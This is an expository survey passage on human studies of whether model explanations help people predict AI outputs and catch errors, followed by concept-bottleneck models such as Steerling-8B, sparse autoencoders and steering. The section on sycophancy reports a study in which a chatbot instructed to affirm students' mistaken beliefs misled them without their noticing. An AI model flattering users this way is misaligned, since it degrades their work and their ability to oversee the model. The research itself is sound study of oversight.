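At the clinic, a capable simulator would correctly predict most labels without the explanation, because most messages about opening hours are plainly routine. The software firm would learn more from refill requests from seriously ill patients. Without the explanation, a simulator with some medical knowledge would predict that the model marks these as urgent, when it actually marks them as routine.

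## Experiments on people's ability to predict a model and catch its errors

Simulators are easy to test, but a clinic wants to know whether an explanation would help its nurses. Researchers study this by giving people a task with and without an explanation and comparing the results. The task is usually to predict what a model will do or to notice when it is wrong, and someone can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, a receptionist might predict that the model will label the inhaler message routine without realising that this is dangerous, while a physician would see the danger but might not have predicted the label.

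### Early tests of prediction

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and another used facts such as age and education to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the main test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made their predictions again. In a counterfactual test, they saw the model's output for one input and predicted its output for an edited version of that input, first without an explanation and then with one.

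Hase and Bansal's design avoided two common flaws. They didn't show people explanations of the inputs they were tested on, as some earlier studies had, because those explanations can give away the model's output. They also balanced the model's correct and incorrect outputs, as ConSim later did, so that people couldn't predict the outputs just by knowing the right answers.

Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs for reviews and 70.7% for incomes. The following figures show how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw explanations, with both versions of the test combined.

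| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (scores for individual words or facts) | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that usually gives the same output) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype (a similar known example) | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary (edits that would change the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

The margins of error were about 9 to 13 points, so only LIME's effect on the income task was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a useful gain of five points in the other cases. LIME may have done better on incomes because the same few facts appear for every person, while a word that mattered in one review may not appear in the next.

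When Hase and Bansal combined the two datasets, prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual version of the test by 9.5 points. But they made 20 comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 looks significant by chance. Students also had more practice by the time they made their second predictions, which could explain part of any gain.

The students' ratings of an explanation's quality didn't predict how much it helped them in the counterfactual test. They rated the combination of all four methods among the best, yet it brought no clear improvement.

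### Generalising from a single answer

People also predict models without any explanation, by extrapolating from answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, argue that this affects how well a model performs in practice, because people choose which questions to give it. Let *h*(*x* | *f*) be the probability that someone gives question *x* to model *f*, and let *t*(*x*, *f*) be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise. The model's performance in use is then

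sum over all questions of *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*)

An ordinary benchmark uses the same questions for every model, so a model that can answer more of them always scores higher. That model may still do worse in use, when users choose the questions. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, the first model can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees that the first model is limited gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user assumes that the second model can do all three. If they give it equal numbers of each, it gets a third wrong.

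To study how people extrapolate, Vafa and colleagues asked paid online participants how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how the model had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used it to choose later questions for the survey.

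The researchers then used their model of people's judgements to estimate which questions people would trust various language models to answer. Larger models did better on these questions when mistakes had minor consequences, but larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse when the consequences were serious, because people became overconfident about them after a short interaction.

That last finding is partly a calculation, since the participants didn't use GPT-4 for anything. They also based each judgement on a single answer, while the students Viana and colleagues interviewed had tried their models on many tasks. But the finding suggests why a nurse who has watched a model answer hard medical questions might trust it too readily to sort messages.

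### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

A model's own explanation might correct such mistakes. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth tested 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The students saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw an explanation from GPT-4, either a chain of thought or a justification written after the answer. Hong and Roth told them to guess the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

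The students' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The normalised gain in accuracy, as Mayne and colleagues define it, was

(0.634 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614) ≈ 0.05

The same calculation for confidence gives (4.38 − 3.21) / (5 − 3.21) ≈ 0.65. The students moved 5% of the way to perfect accuracy but 65% of the way to complete confidence. The comparison is loose because a confidence rating isn't a probability, but they clearly felt they had learned much more than they had.

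Hong and Roth's results are weak evidence for their conclusion that explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour. They evaluated 700 predictions in each phase, so the gain was about 15 correct predictions, and chance alone would often produce a difference of that size.

Another problem is that the explanations always came in the second phase, so practice may have raised both accuracy and confidence. A control group that did both phases without explanations would have shown how much of the change came from practice. The instructions also encouraged students to refer to the explanation when giving their reasons, which may have made them feel they ought to find it useful.

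The type of follow-up question mattered much more than the explanation did.

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes an assumption ("If there were no king but a president …") | 36% | 40% |
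| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the students did worse than chance when an assumption changed, even with an explanation. Each row covers only 100 predictions per phase, which is too few to tell whether explanations help more with some types than with others.

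When language models made the predictions instead of students, explanations raised the models' accuracy far more, by about 30 points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, and about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But these judges could decline to predict, which counted as a wrong answer, while the students had to guess.

This makes the judges' gain look larger than it was. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo made predictions on 77.2% of the GPT-3.5-written questions when it read GPT-4's chains of thought, up from 44.2% without them. Its overall accuracy rose from 35.8% to 65.9%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 80.8% to 85.4%. If its declined questions were scored as coin tosses, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 63.7% to 77.3%, a gain of 13.6 points instead of 30.1, though still more than the students'.

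People's predictions matched a judge's on only about 60% of the questions that both answered, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. An explanation that scores well with a judge may therefore do little for a person.

### When an explanation helps someone predict

The students also wrote down the reasons for their predictions. From these, Hong and Roth describe four typical situations.

Explanations that stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question helped participants predict the model's answer. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that offer free or cheap school lunches to eligible students. From this, a participant inferred that few students are guaranteed a lunch, and used that inference to predict the next answer.

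Explanations made little difference when the follow-up was almost the same as the original question, because students already expected the same answer.

Students remained unsure when the follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. For example, according to one explanation, a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". When the follow-up changed the conditions, the student couldn't tell whether the model would still answer yes.

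Finally, a persuasive detail in an explanation could lead someone to abandon a correct prediction. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

Hong and Roth chose these cases as illustrations and don't report how common each was. At the clinic, an explanation that names the refill would be the first kind, because the nurse can apply it to the next message.

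### Accepting advice, right or wrong

A nurse has to decide whether to accept a model's label, but she doesn't usually need to predict it, because she can see it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations could help a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They observed that in earlier studies, explanations had improved people's decisions only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the team.

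When a model is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy. Suppose a nurse labels 70% of messages correctly and the model 90%. If a meaningless explanation leads her to accept every label the model gives, her accuracy rises to 90%. But the model alone would be just as accurate, and she no longer catches any of its mistakes.

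Bansal and colleagues tested people on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

### Errors in a chain of thought

A chain of thought gives people more to check than a recommendation does. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people check it. Each of 800 paid online workers saw a picture, a description of a situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

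The workers said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The last column in this table gives the share of cases in which a worker missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at least 5.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Missed the flaw and relied on the model |
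|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

People found missing steps hardest to detect. A contradiction or an invented detail appears in the text, but readers have to infer that a step is missing. Some people may also have noticed the gap but thought the step too obvious to state, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

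The hint tests showed that a model's reasoning often omits something that influenced its answer. Such an omission is probably even harder to notice than a missing step. If the clinic's model follows the receptionist's opinion and then writes a complete medical argument for "routine", a nurse reading the argument will find no gap in it.

Of the people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while those who reported an error gave 1.99. Park and colleagues conclude that when people miss an error, they rely on the model as if its reasoning were sound. But people who already disagreed with the verdict may have looked harder for errors. Participants also answered the question about errors before they rated their trust, and those who had just reported an error might have felt obliged to give a low rating.

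Park and colleagues also varied the tone, using words like "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" and "clearly" in others. People reported errors in 50.4% of cases with the hesitant wording, 47.0% with the original wording and 40.5% with the confident wording. Their agreement and trust barely changed. These percentages seem to include cases with sound reasoning, since all three are well below the average of about 58% for the flawed versions. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. However, the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that people also missed more real errors.

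Having another model check the reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Park and colleagues gave the same material to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models caught 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the missing steps. A prompt specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but also produced false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

### The format people like

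Developers can change how a model lays out its reasoning without changing the model. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six reasoning formats, all produced by GPT-5, in a study of 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from several documents.

Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, in random order, and looked for errors. Some versions contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants also rated how far they would rely on the reasoning and chose the format they liked best overall.

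| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located | Reliance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Chain of thought chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
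| Reusable template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats but find errors better in a plain chain of thought. The comparison with the plan format supports this, since people located 95.5% of the errors in the plain chain and only 57.1% in the plan. The evidence against the subproblem format is weaker, because people located 90.5% of the errors there, almost as many as in the plain chain.

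The other differences are small. The plan was more popular than the plain chain by only 13 people to 11. Each participant checked only one version in each format, so the error rates also depend on few answers. Two mistakes in 26 answers would give the false-alarm rate of 7.7%, and five in 24 would give the rate of 20.8%. A larger study might not find the same order.

Lim and colleagues also tested the formats differently. For problems based on several documents, they planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats, because they could edit these cleanly. Of 140 candidate problems, they kept 27 that GPT-5 had solved in every format, so these were probably easier for it than average. Participants saw the same problem six times, so they could have noticed an error in one version by remembering another.

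Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, and they often disagreed, whatever the format of the solution. Headings and numbered parts show how a solution is organised, but readers still have to work out which parts matter.

The raw reasoning of models trained to think at length may be much harder to follow than summaries of it. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four kinds of reasoning, with 25 people per kind. People rated their understanding of DeepSeek R1's reasoning at about 3.5 out of 5. Summaries of the same reasoning scored 4.55, and reasoning that a simple program had generated from the relevant facts scored almost the same. People rated the mental effort of reading R1's reasoning at 4.65, compared with 2.87 for the summaries.

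Yet when Bhambri and colleagues trained four smaller models on each kind of reasoning, R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of them. The text that is best for training a model can therefore be the worst for a human reader. However, participants only rated the reasoning and did not have to find errors in it. A summary could be easier to read because it leaves out the step where the model went wrong.

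Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users, who described similar difficulties with reading long chains of thought. They complained of length, repetition and abrupt jumps, and four couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises when the model revised its earlier steps. Chen and colleagues built a tool that looks for factual and logical errors and diagrams how the steps depend on each other. The 16 people who tried it found it helpful, but as with the planned solutions in Lim and colleagues' experiment, their opinion doesn't establish how many errors they would catch.

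### Knowing how the assistant works

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch more of a system's mistakes when they have a general understanding of how it works. The 48 participants knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a video on how to use an assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it produced its suggestions. Everyone then wrote a job application letter. The assistant offered five suggestions at a time, two of which contained a planted grammar or spelling mistake.

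The group that learned how the assistant worked did better on questions about it, but their letters contained more language errors. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

Other explanations are possible. The better-informed group's video lasted almost nine minutes, compared with four for the other group's, so they may have been more tired. It also explained that the software filters suggestions before displaying them, which could have made the suggestions seem safer than they were. Only 10 of the 24 people in this group were native English speakers, compared with 16 in the other group. The researchers found no sign that this explained the result, but they had too few participants to be sure. The difference was reversed in their pilot study of eight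 people, where faulty suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by the better-informed group and 22% of those accepted by the other.

The experiment is still a useful warning because most participants in both groups noticed that the assistant made mistakes, yet some errors ended up in their letters. A nurse who has passed a course on how language models work could likewise accept a wrong label when busy.

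### An assistant that agrees with its user

Users may notice grammar mistakes more easily than a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever they believe. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates, all beginners in machine learning, to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1, but the researchers instructed one to be sycophantic and support the student's beliefs, including mistaken ones.

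The researchers measured improvement on a scale from 0% for the faulty program to 100% for the repaired version. Students improved their programs by an average of 49.3% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the more sycophantic one. They followed unhelpful advice in about 47% of their interactions with the more sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the less sycophantic one.

Most students didn't realise what was happening. Twelve noticed no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only things like formatting, tone or depth. The students rated both chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. Some thought they had got poorer answers because they had asked bad questions. When the other chatbot corrected one student's mistaken belief, the student ignored the correction and rated that chatbot as less reliable.

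The gap would probably be smaller with an ordinary chatbot. Bo and colleagues gave a hidden model the solutions so that it could identify students' misconceptions and pass them to both chatbots. This gave the less sycophantic one more information than a normal assistant would have. They also had students write down their theories before they began, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with. The sycophantic chatbot also gave less accurate answers to questions based on a misconception, so the two chatbots differed in more than tone.

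The students' ratings help explain why OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update didn't stop its release. If people can't tell that a chatbot is misleading them, asking whether they like it won't reveal the problem, but comparing their finished work might.

### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on incorrect answers and more appropriately on correct ones when the model provided sources. Sources give readers something outside the model to check, though the researchers caution that broken links or worthless sources probably wouldn't help.

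Contradictions within an explanation also served as a warning. If the clinic's model wrote that the patient's symptoms were mild and later that breathlessness needs urgent attention, a nurse would have reason to doubt the label even without knowing which statement was right. Park and colleagues similarly found that participants detected contradictions most easily. Developers who train a model to write more consistent explanations without making its answers more accurate therefore remove one of the few signs of error that people notice.

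These findings suggest that an explanation informs people, rather than only persuading them, when it gives them a reason to reject a wrong answer as well as to accept a right one. Sources and contradictions do this, while a confident tone or a plausible detail can make any answer more convincing. Lim and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people do so only when it takes little effort. A link to the clinic's guideline on breathlessness would meet both conditions if it led straight to the relevant paragraph, but probably not if it led to the whole 80-page document.

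A source can show that an answer is wrong, but not why the model gave it. The nurse would learn from the guideline that the inhaler message is urgent. She still wouldn't know that the model had classified it as routine because of the word "refill", so she couldn't predict the model's next mistake.

### What short experiments leave out

Most participants were students or paid online workers doing a short task, with no patient at risk. A nurse has more at stake and knows more about medicine, which should help her notice mistakes. But she also has a full inbox, and nobody asks her whether each explanation contains an error. Park and colleagues asked every participant that question, so their detection rates may be higher than those in ordinary use.

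Errors were also unusually common in these experiments. For example, two in five of the writing assistant's suggestions were faulty. Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 explanations at the clinic have a missing step, and that nurses perform like Park and colleagues' participants. They would catch about 20 of the 50 flawed explanations and wrongly report errors in about 147 of the 950 sound ones. Only about one report in eight would be correct, and the nurses might soon stop reporting errors. People may also pay less attention when errors are rare, so the nurses might catch fewer than 20.

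Except in the studies of the writing assistant and the sycophantic chatbot, people mostly judged fixed text. Unlike in an explanation dialogue, they couldn't ask the model follow-up questions, such as what it would do if a patient also had chest pain.

Short experiments can't measure what people learn over months of use, either. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical users learned to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation only after seeing many such answers. A nurse might likewise learn that the model is often wrong when it describes symptoms as mild. In Park and colleagues' experiment, each person saw just one explanation, so nobody could learn such a pattern.

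## Models whose internal representations people can read

Most of the explanations in these experiments described models trained only to give good answers. Developers can also train a model to express some of its intermediate results as named concepts and compute its answer from those. People can then read the concepts directly instead of trying to reconstruct them afterwards.

### The concept bottleneck

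A concept bottleneck splits a model in two. The first part turns the input into scores for named concepts, and the second part computes the output from those scores. In the simplest version, the second part multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

Each training example needs concept labels as well as the right answer. Training reduces two measures of error, called losses. The concept loss compares the scores with the concept labels, and the prediction loss compares the output with the right answer. Without the concept loss, the score called "chest pain" could represent anything that helped with the prediction.

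Suppose the software firm rebuilds the clinic's sorting model in this way. A patient writes, "Could I get a refill of my heart tablets? I've had chest pain since this morning." The model adds up the evidence that the message is urgent:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.7 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| Refill request | 1.0 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Residual | – | – | +0.2 |
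| Total | | | −0.3 |

The residual is the part of the prediction that no named concept accounts for. A strict bottleneck has none, but many newer models allow one. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) turns a total of −0.3 into a 43% probability of "urgent", so the model marks the message as routine. The nurse can see that the refill request caused this. If she sets its score to zero, the total rises to 2.3 and the probability to 91%.

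She can make this correction without retraining the model and can calculate its effect in advance, but it applies to only one message. The firm could set the weight for refill requests to zero everywhere, but it would then have to check what happens to hundreds of ordinary requests. The table also doesn't explain why chest pain scored 0.7 and not 1.0, because an ordinary neural network within the model computes the scores.

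### From classifiers to generated text

Koh and others introduced concept bottlenecks in 2020 for classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) notes that the early work used images and tables. In July 2024, *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* still found no concept bottleneck that worked on large text benchmarks, and proposed one called CB-LLM.

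*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extended CB-LLM from classifying text to generating it. Some of the model's neurons each represent a named concept, and the final layer connects them to the tokens it can produce. The neurons' accuracy at detecting concepts in a prompt was less than 1% below that of a Llama 3 model trained only for that task. Setting the "sport" neuron to a high value should make the model write about sport.

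The concepts in CB-LLM covered narrow subjects. Madsen and colleagues point out that, for a collection of news articles, they were categories such as world, sport, business and technology. These are too few to explain much of what a general chatbot writes. Backpack models, which Hewitt and others introduced in 2023, don't need a list of concepts. They give each token several "sense vectors", which represent different aspects of its meaning. But the vectors have no names, so people have to work out what each one represents.

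Another solution is to combine labeled concepts with unlabeled ones. In 2024, Ismail and others built generative models with "known" concepts, which had labels, and an "unknown" part that learned to represent everything else. Ismail later led the design of the largest model of this kind, Steerling-8B.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B as a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked (hidden) tokens in its training text. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in, not necessarily from left to right.

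Madsen and colleagues pair each concept's variable inside the model with a description for people: a short label, a one-sentence definition and some typical words. Guide Labs needed the descriptions before training began, and found no existing list that was broad enough. It built its own library, Atlas, in three steps:

1. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, read 44 million short passages and wrote about 500 million tags for them, such as "missing pet incident".
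2. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral name the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left more than 33,000 concepts.
3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to passages, and then labelled the whole training text of about 11 billion passages.

The process lost some accuracy. When Mistral rated how well tags and concepts fitted their passages on a scale from 1 to 5, the original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts from the second step 3.50, and the smaller model's labels only 2.94. Most of the library reflects the training text, so 38% of the concepts concern science and only 8% medicine.

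Guide Labs then tested whether the labels made sense to people. Without seeing the labels, nine participants tried to name concepts from lists of words that were unusually common in passages with each concept. Across 100 concepts, they judged the words recognisable as a concept in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

In a second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

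| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A different concept from the same subject area | 2.08 |

Mistral therefore seems to name a list of words at least as well as people do. But the study covered 34 of more than 33,000 concepts, and the words came from the training text, so the study doesn't show what the variables inside Steerling represent.

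To check the variables, Guide Labs listed the tokens each concept makes most likely and had Mistral rate how well they matched the label. The final version of Steerling averaged 3.81 out of 5, where 4 means most tokens fit and 3 means many are off-topic. Mistral had also written the tags and labels, so the same error could have affected the tags, labels and ratings without being noticed.

### The concept layer

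Steerling's main network produces an internal state for each position in the text, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would compute its next token directly from this state. Steerling first passes it through a concept layer, which scores the known concepts and 101,196 unknown ones and splits the state into three parts:

state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The final step of the model is linear, so the raw score of each possible token splits in the same way:

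ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here ℓ_y is the raw score of token *y*, φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept *c* and ρ(y) is the contribution of the residual. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any token.

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training ensures five conditions:

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
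- Agreement: the explanation correctly predicts what will happen if someone changes a variable, within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for such changes.
- Interpretation: each label accurately describes what its variable represents.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The three parts add up exactly to the state only because Guide Labs computes the residual by subtracting the concepts from the state. We could get an equally exact decomposition of any language model's state by picking 160 directions at random and calling the remainder a residual. That decomposition would be useless because the directions would mean nothing and the residual would contain nearly all of the state.

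Guide Labs therefore trained the model to rely on the concepts. During training, it randomly removed parts of the residual so the model could not depend on them. One loss trained the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones missed, and another penalised overlap between the two groups.

The residual accounted for about 15% of predictions after the main training and 11% in the final version. But this measure counts the unknown concepts as explained, even though they had no labels during training and outnumber the known ones three to one, so it doesn't show how much of an answer people can read.

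The measure also adds up the known concepts' contributions before comparing their combined size with the residual. In the clinic example, +2.1 and −2.6 add up to −0.5, so the residual of 0.2 would count as 0.2/(0.5 + 0.2), or 29%, although it is much smaller than either contribution.

Removing the residual would put everything through the concepts, but Guide Labs found that this made a smaller trial model worse. Its accuracy fell from 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings. Guessing would get 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing.

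### Tracing an answer

A developer can see which input words and which concepts contributed most to any passage Steerling writes, along with similar passages from the training text.

The word scores come from Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. Steerling trained on masked text, so this baseline avoids the unfamiliar gaps that deleting words creates. However, Integrated Gradients also uses points partway between the mask and the word, such as half mask and half "refill", which never occurred in training. Masking the word completely and rerunning the model would avoid this problem but require an extra run for every word tested.

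The similar passages come from a search of all 11 billion. Madsen and colleagues caution that similarity doesn't mean influence. The search index stores representations from a different model, and a small network translates Steerling's representations to match them, so the results only approximate similarity in Steerling's own representations. If the search found four old refill requests marked "routine", the software firm would have a good lead but not proof that they caused the rule.

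### What it costs

Guide Labs trained ordinary language models and diffusion models with and without the concept layer, at several sizes and amounts of compute, to test whether the layer makes a model weaker. Madsen and colleagues conclude that it shifts the scaling curves by a small, fixed amount. They also found that larger training runs made the model better at detecting concepts and reduced the residual's share. The layer takes up about 4% of the parameters in Steerling and would take up less than 1% in a frontier model if the library stayed the same size.

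These comparisons cover a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract. The largest model compared used about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, while Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², roughly 250 times as many. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. The evidence that the performance penalty stays small in large models is therefore mostly extrapolation.

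The full-size Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, roughly 10% below the 57.8% average of six models from other developers. Those models were all trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Steerling beat Llama 2 7B, which scored 48.2%, but was well behind OLMo 2 7B, which scored 67.3%.

The gap is larger for the versions trained to follow instructions, which are the ones most people would use. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6%, and five similar models averaged 45.4%. We can't tell how much of either gap comes from the concept layer and how much from less computing or different training. Guide Labs ran all of Steerling's tests itself. Since the other models date from 2023 to early 2025, a clinic choosing a model in late 2026 would give up much more than 10% of the performance it could get elsewhere.

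### Finding concepts in a finished model

Retraining is out of the question for most developers, so researchers also look for concepts in models that already exist. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on another model's internal states. Its encoder turns a state *v* into a much longer list of features *z*, most of which are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the state from them. If *v̂* is the rebuilt state, training minimises

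‖*v* − *v̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalises the total activity of the features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Since the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, each one tends to respond to something specific, and people or a language model can name it from the inputs that activate it.

Nobody has to choose the concepts in advance, but the features depend partly on chance. Shani cites Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that only a fraction of features reappeared when they trained an autoencoder from a different random seed. A software firm that documents a "refill" feature may not find the same one after retraining the autoencoder, even if the language model hasn't changed.

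Steerling's fixed library ensures that every training run has a concept called "refill request", but the concept may represent something different each time. As Shani points out, researchers have mostly tested stability in methods applied after training, and still need to develop similar tests for concept bottlenecks.

The features may also not be the ones people want. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on CLIP, a network that processes images for other models. They used software to match each feature to a concept from a list. Although the images came from ImageNet, a standard collection, between 27% and 45% of the concepts on two ImageNet-related lists had no feature. Of 20,000 common English words, 72% had none. These figures may be too high, because the software gives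 each feature only its closest match, so a feature matched to "sofa" doesn't count for "couch".

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether the features could control another model's output. They set one feature to a fixed value while asking LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to describe a blank white picture in one word. They then checked whether the word matched that feature's concept.

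| | Controls the output poorly | Controls the output well |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to interpret | 36.3% of features | 25.0% |
| Easy to interpret | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most features are of little use because only 18.8% do well on both measures. But they set the cutoffs at the average scores, so a feature that controls the output "well" is only better than average. Their table is better evidence that the two qualities are largely unrelated, since we would expect about 17% of features to do well on both if there were no relationship. A convincing label is therefore a poor guide to whether changing a feature will have the expected effect.

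Their remedy combines the two approaches. They removed the weakest features and added a small concept bottleneck for missing concepts that a user can choose. This improved interpretability scores by 32.1% and control scores by 14.5% on average, without retraining the original model. A clinic could have physicians choose the concepts, though the experiments involved only images.

Another remedy is to build sparse features into the model from the start but leave them unlabelled. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) did this at every layer, so that later computation could use only the features. This ensures that the model uses them, which is uncertain for the features a sparse autoencoder finds. But people still have to work out what each feature means, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters took 8 to 14 times as much compute to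 train as an ordinary one of similar ability. Steerling needs much less compute, partly because it has only one concept layer, but everything before that layer is as hard to read as in any other model.

### Steering and prompting

Steering means changing a model's output by raising or lowering an internal variable while the model runs. In a simple bottleneck, the nurse can do this by editing a score. Steerling's developers instead add a concept's direction to the internal state in several layers before the concept layer, so that the model can incorporate the concept into its text.

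Lowering a concept can have side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted the concept of academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The final method therefore lowers only the tokens that the concept favours.

Guide Labs tested steering towards 72 randomly chosen concepts and compared it with a prompt containing each concept's label and description. Mistral rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it was written. The harmonic mean combines the two ratings and is low if either rating is low.

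| Version of Steerling | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After main training | None | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training | Prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training | Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training | Steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did but made the writing worse, and for about a third of the concepts it had no effect at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered steering during training. Results improved when they added short training phases in which the model practised responding to steering. Steering still only roughly matched the prompt, and the prompt's score came from the earlier, weaker version of the model.

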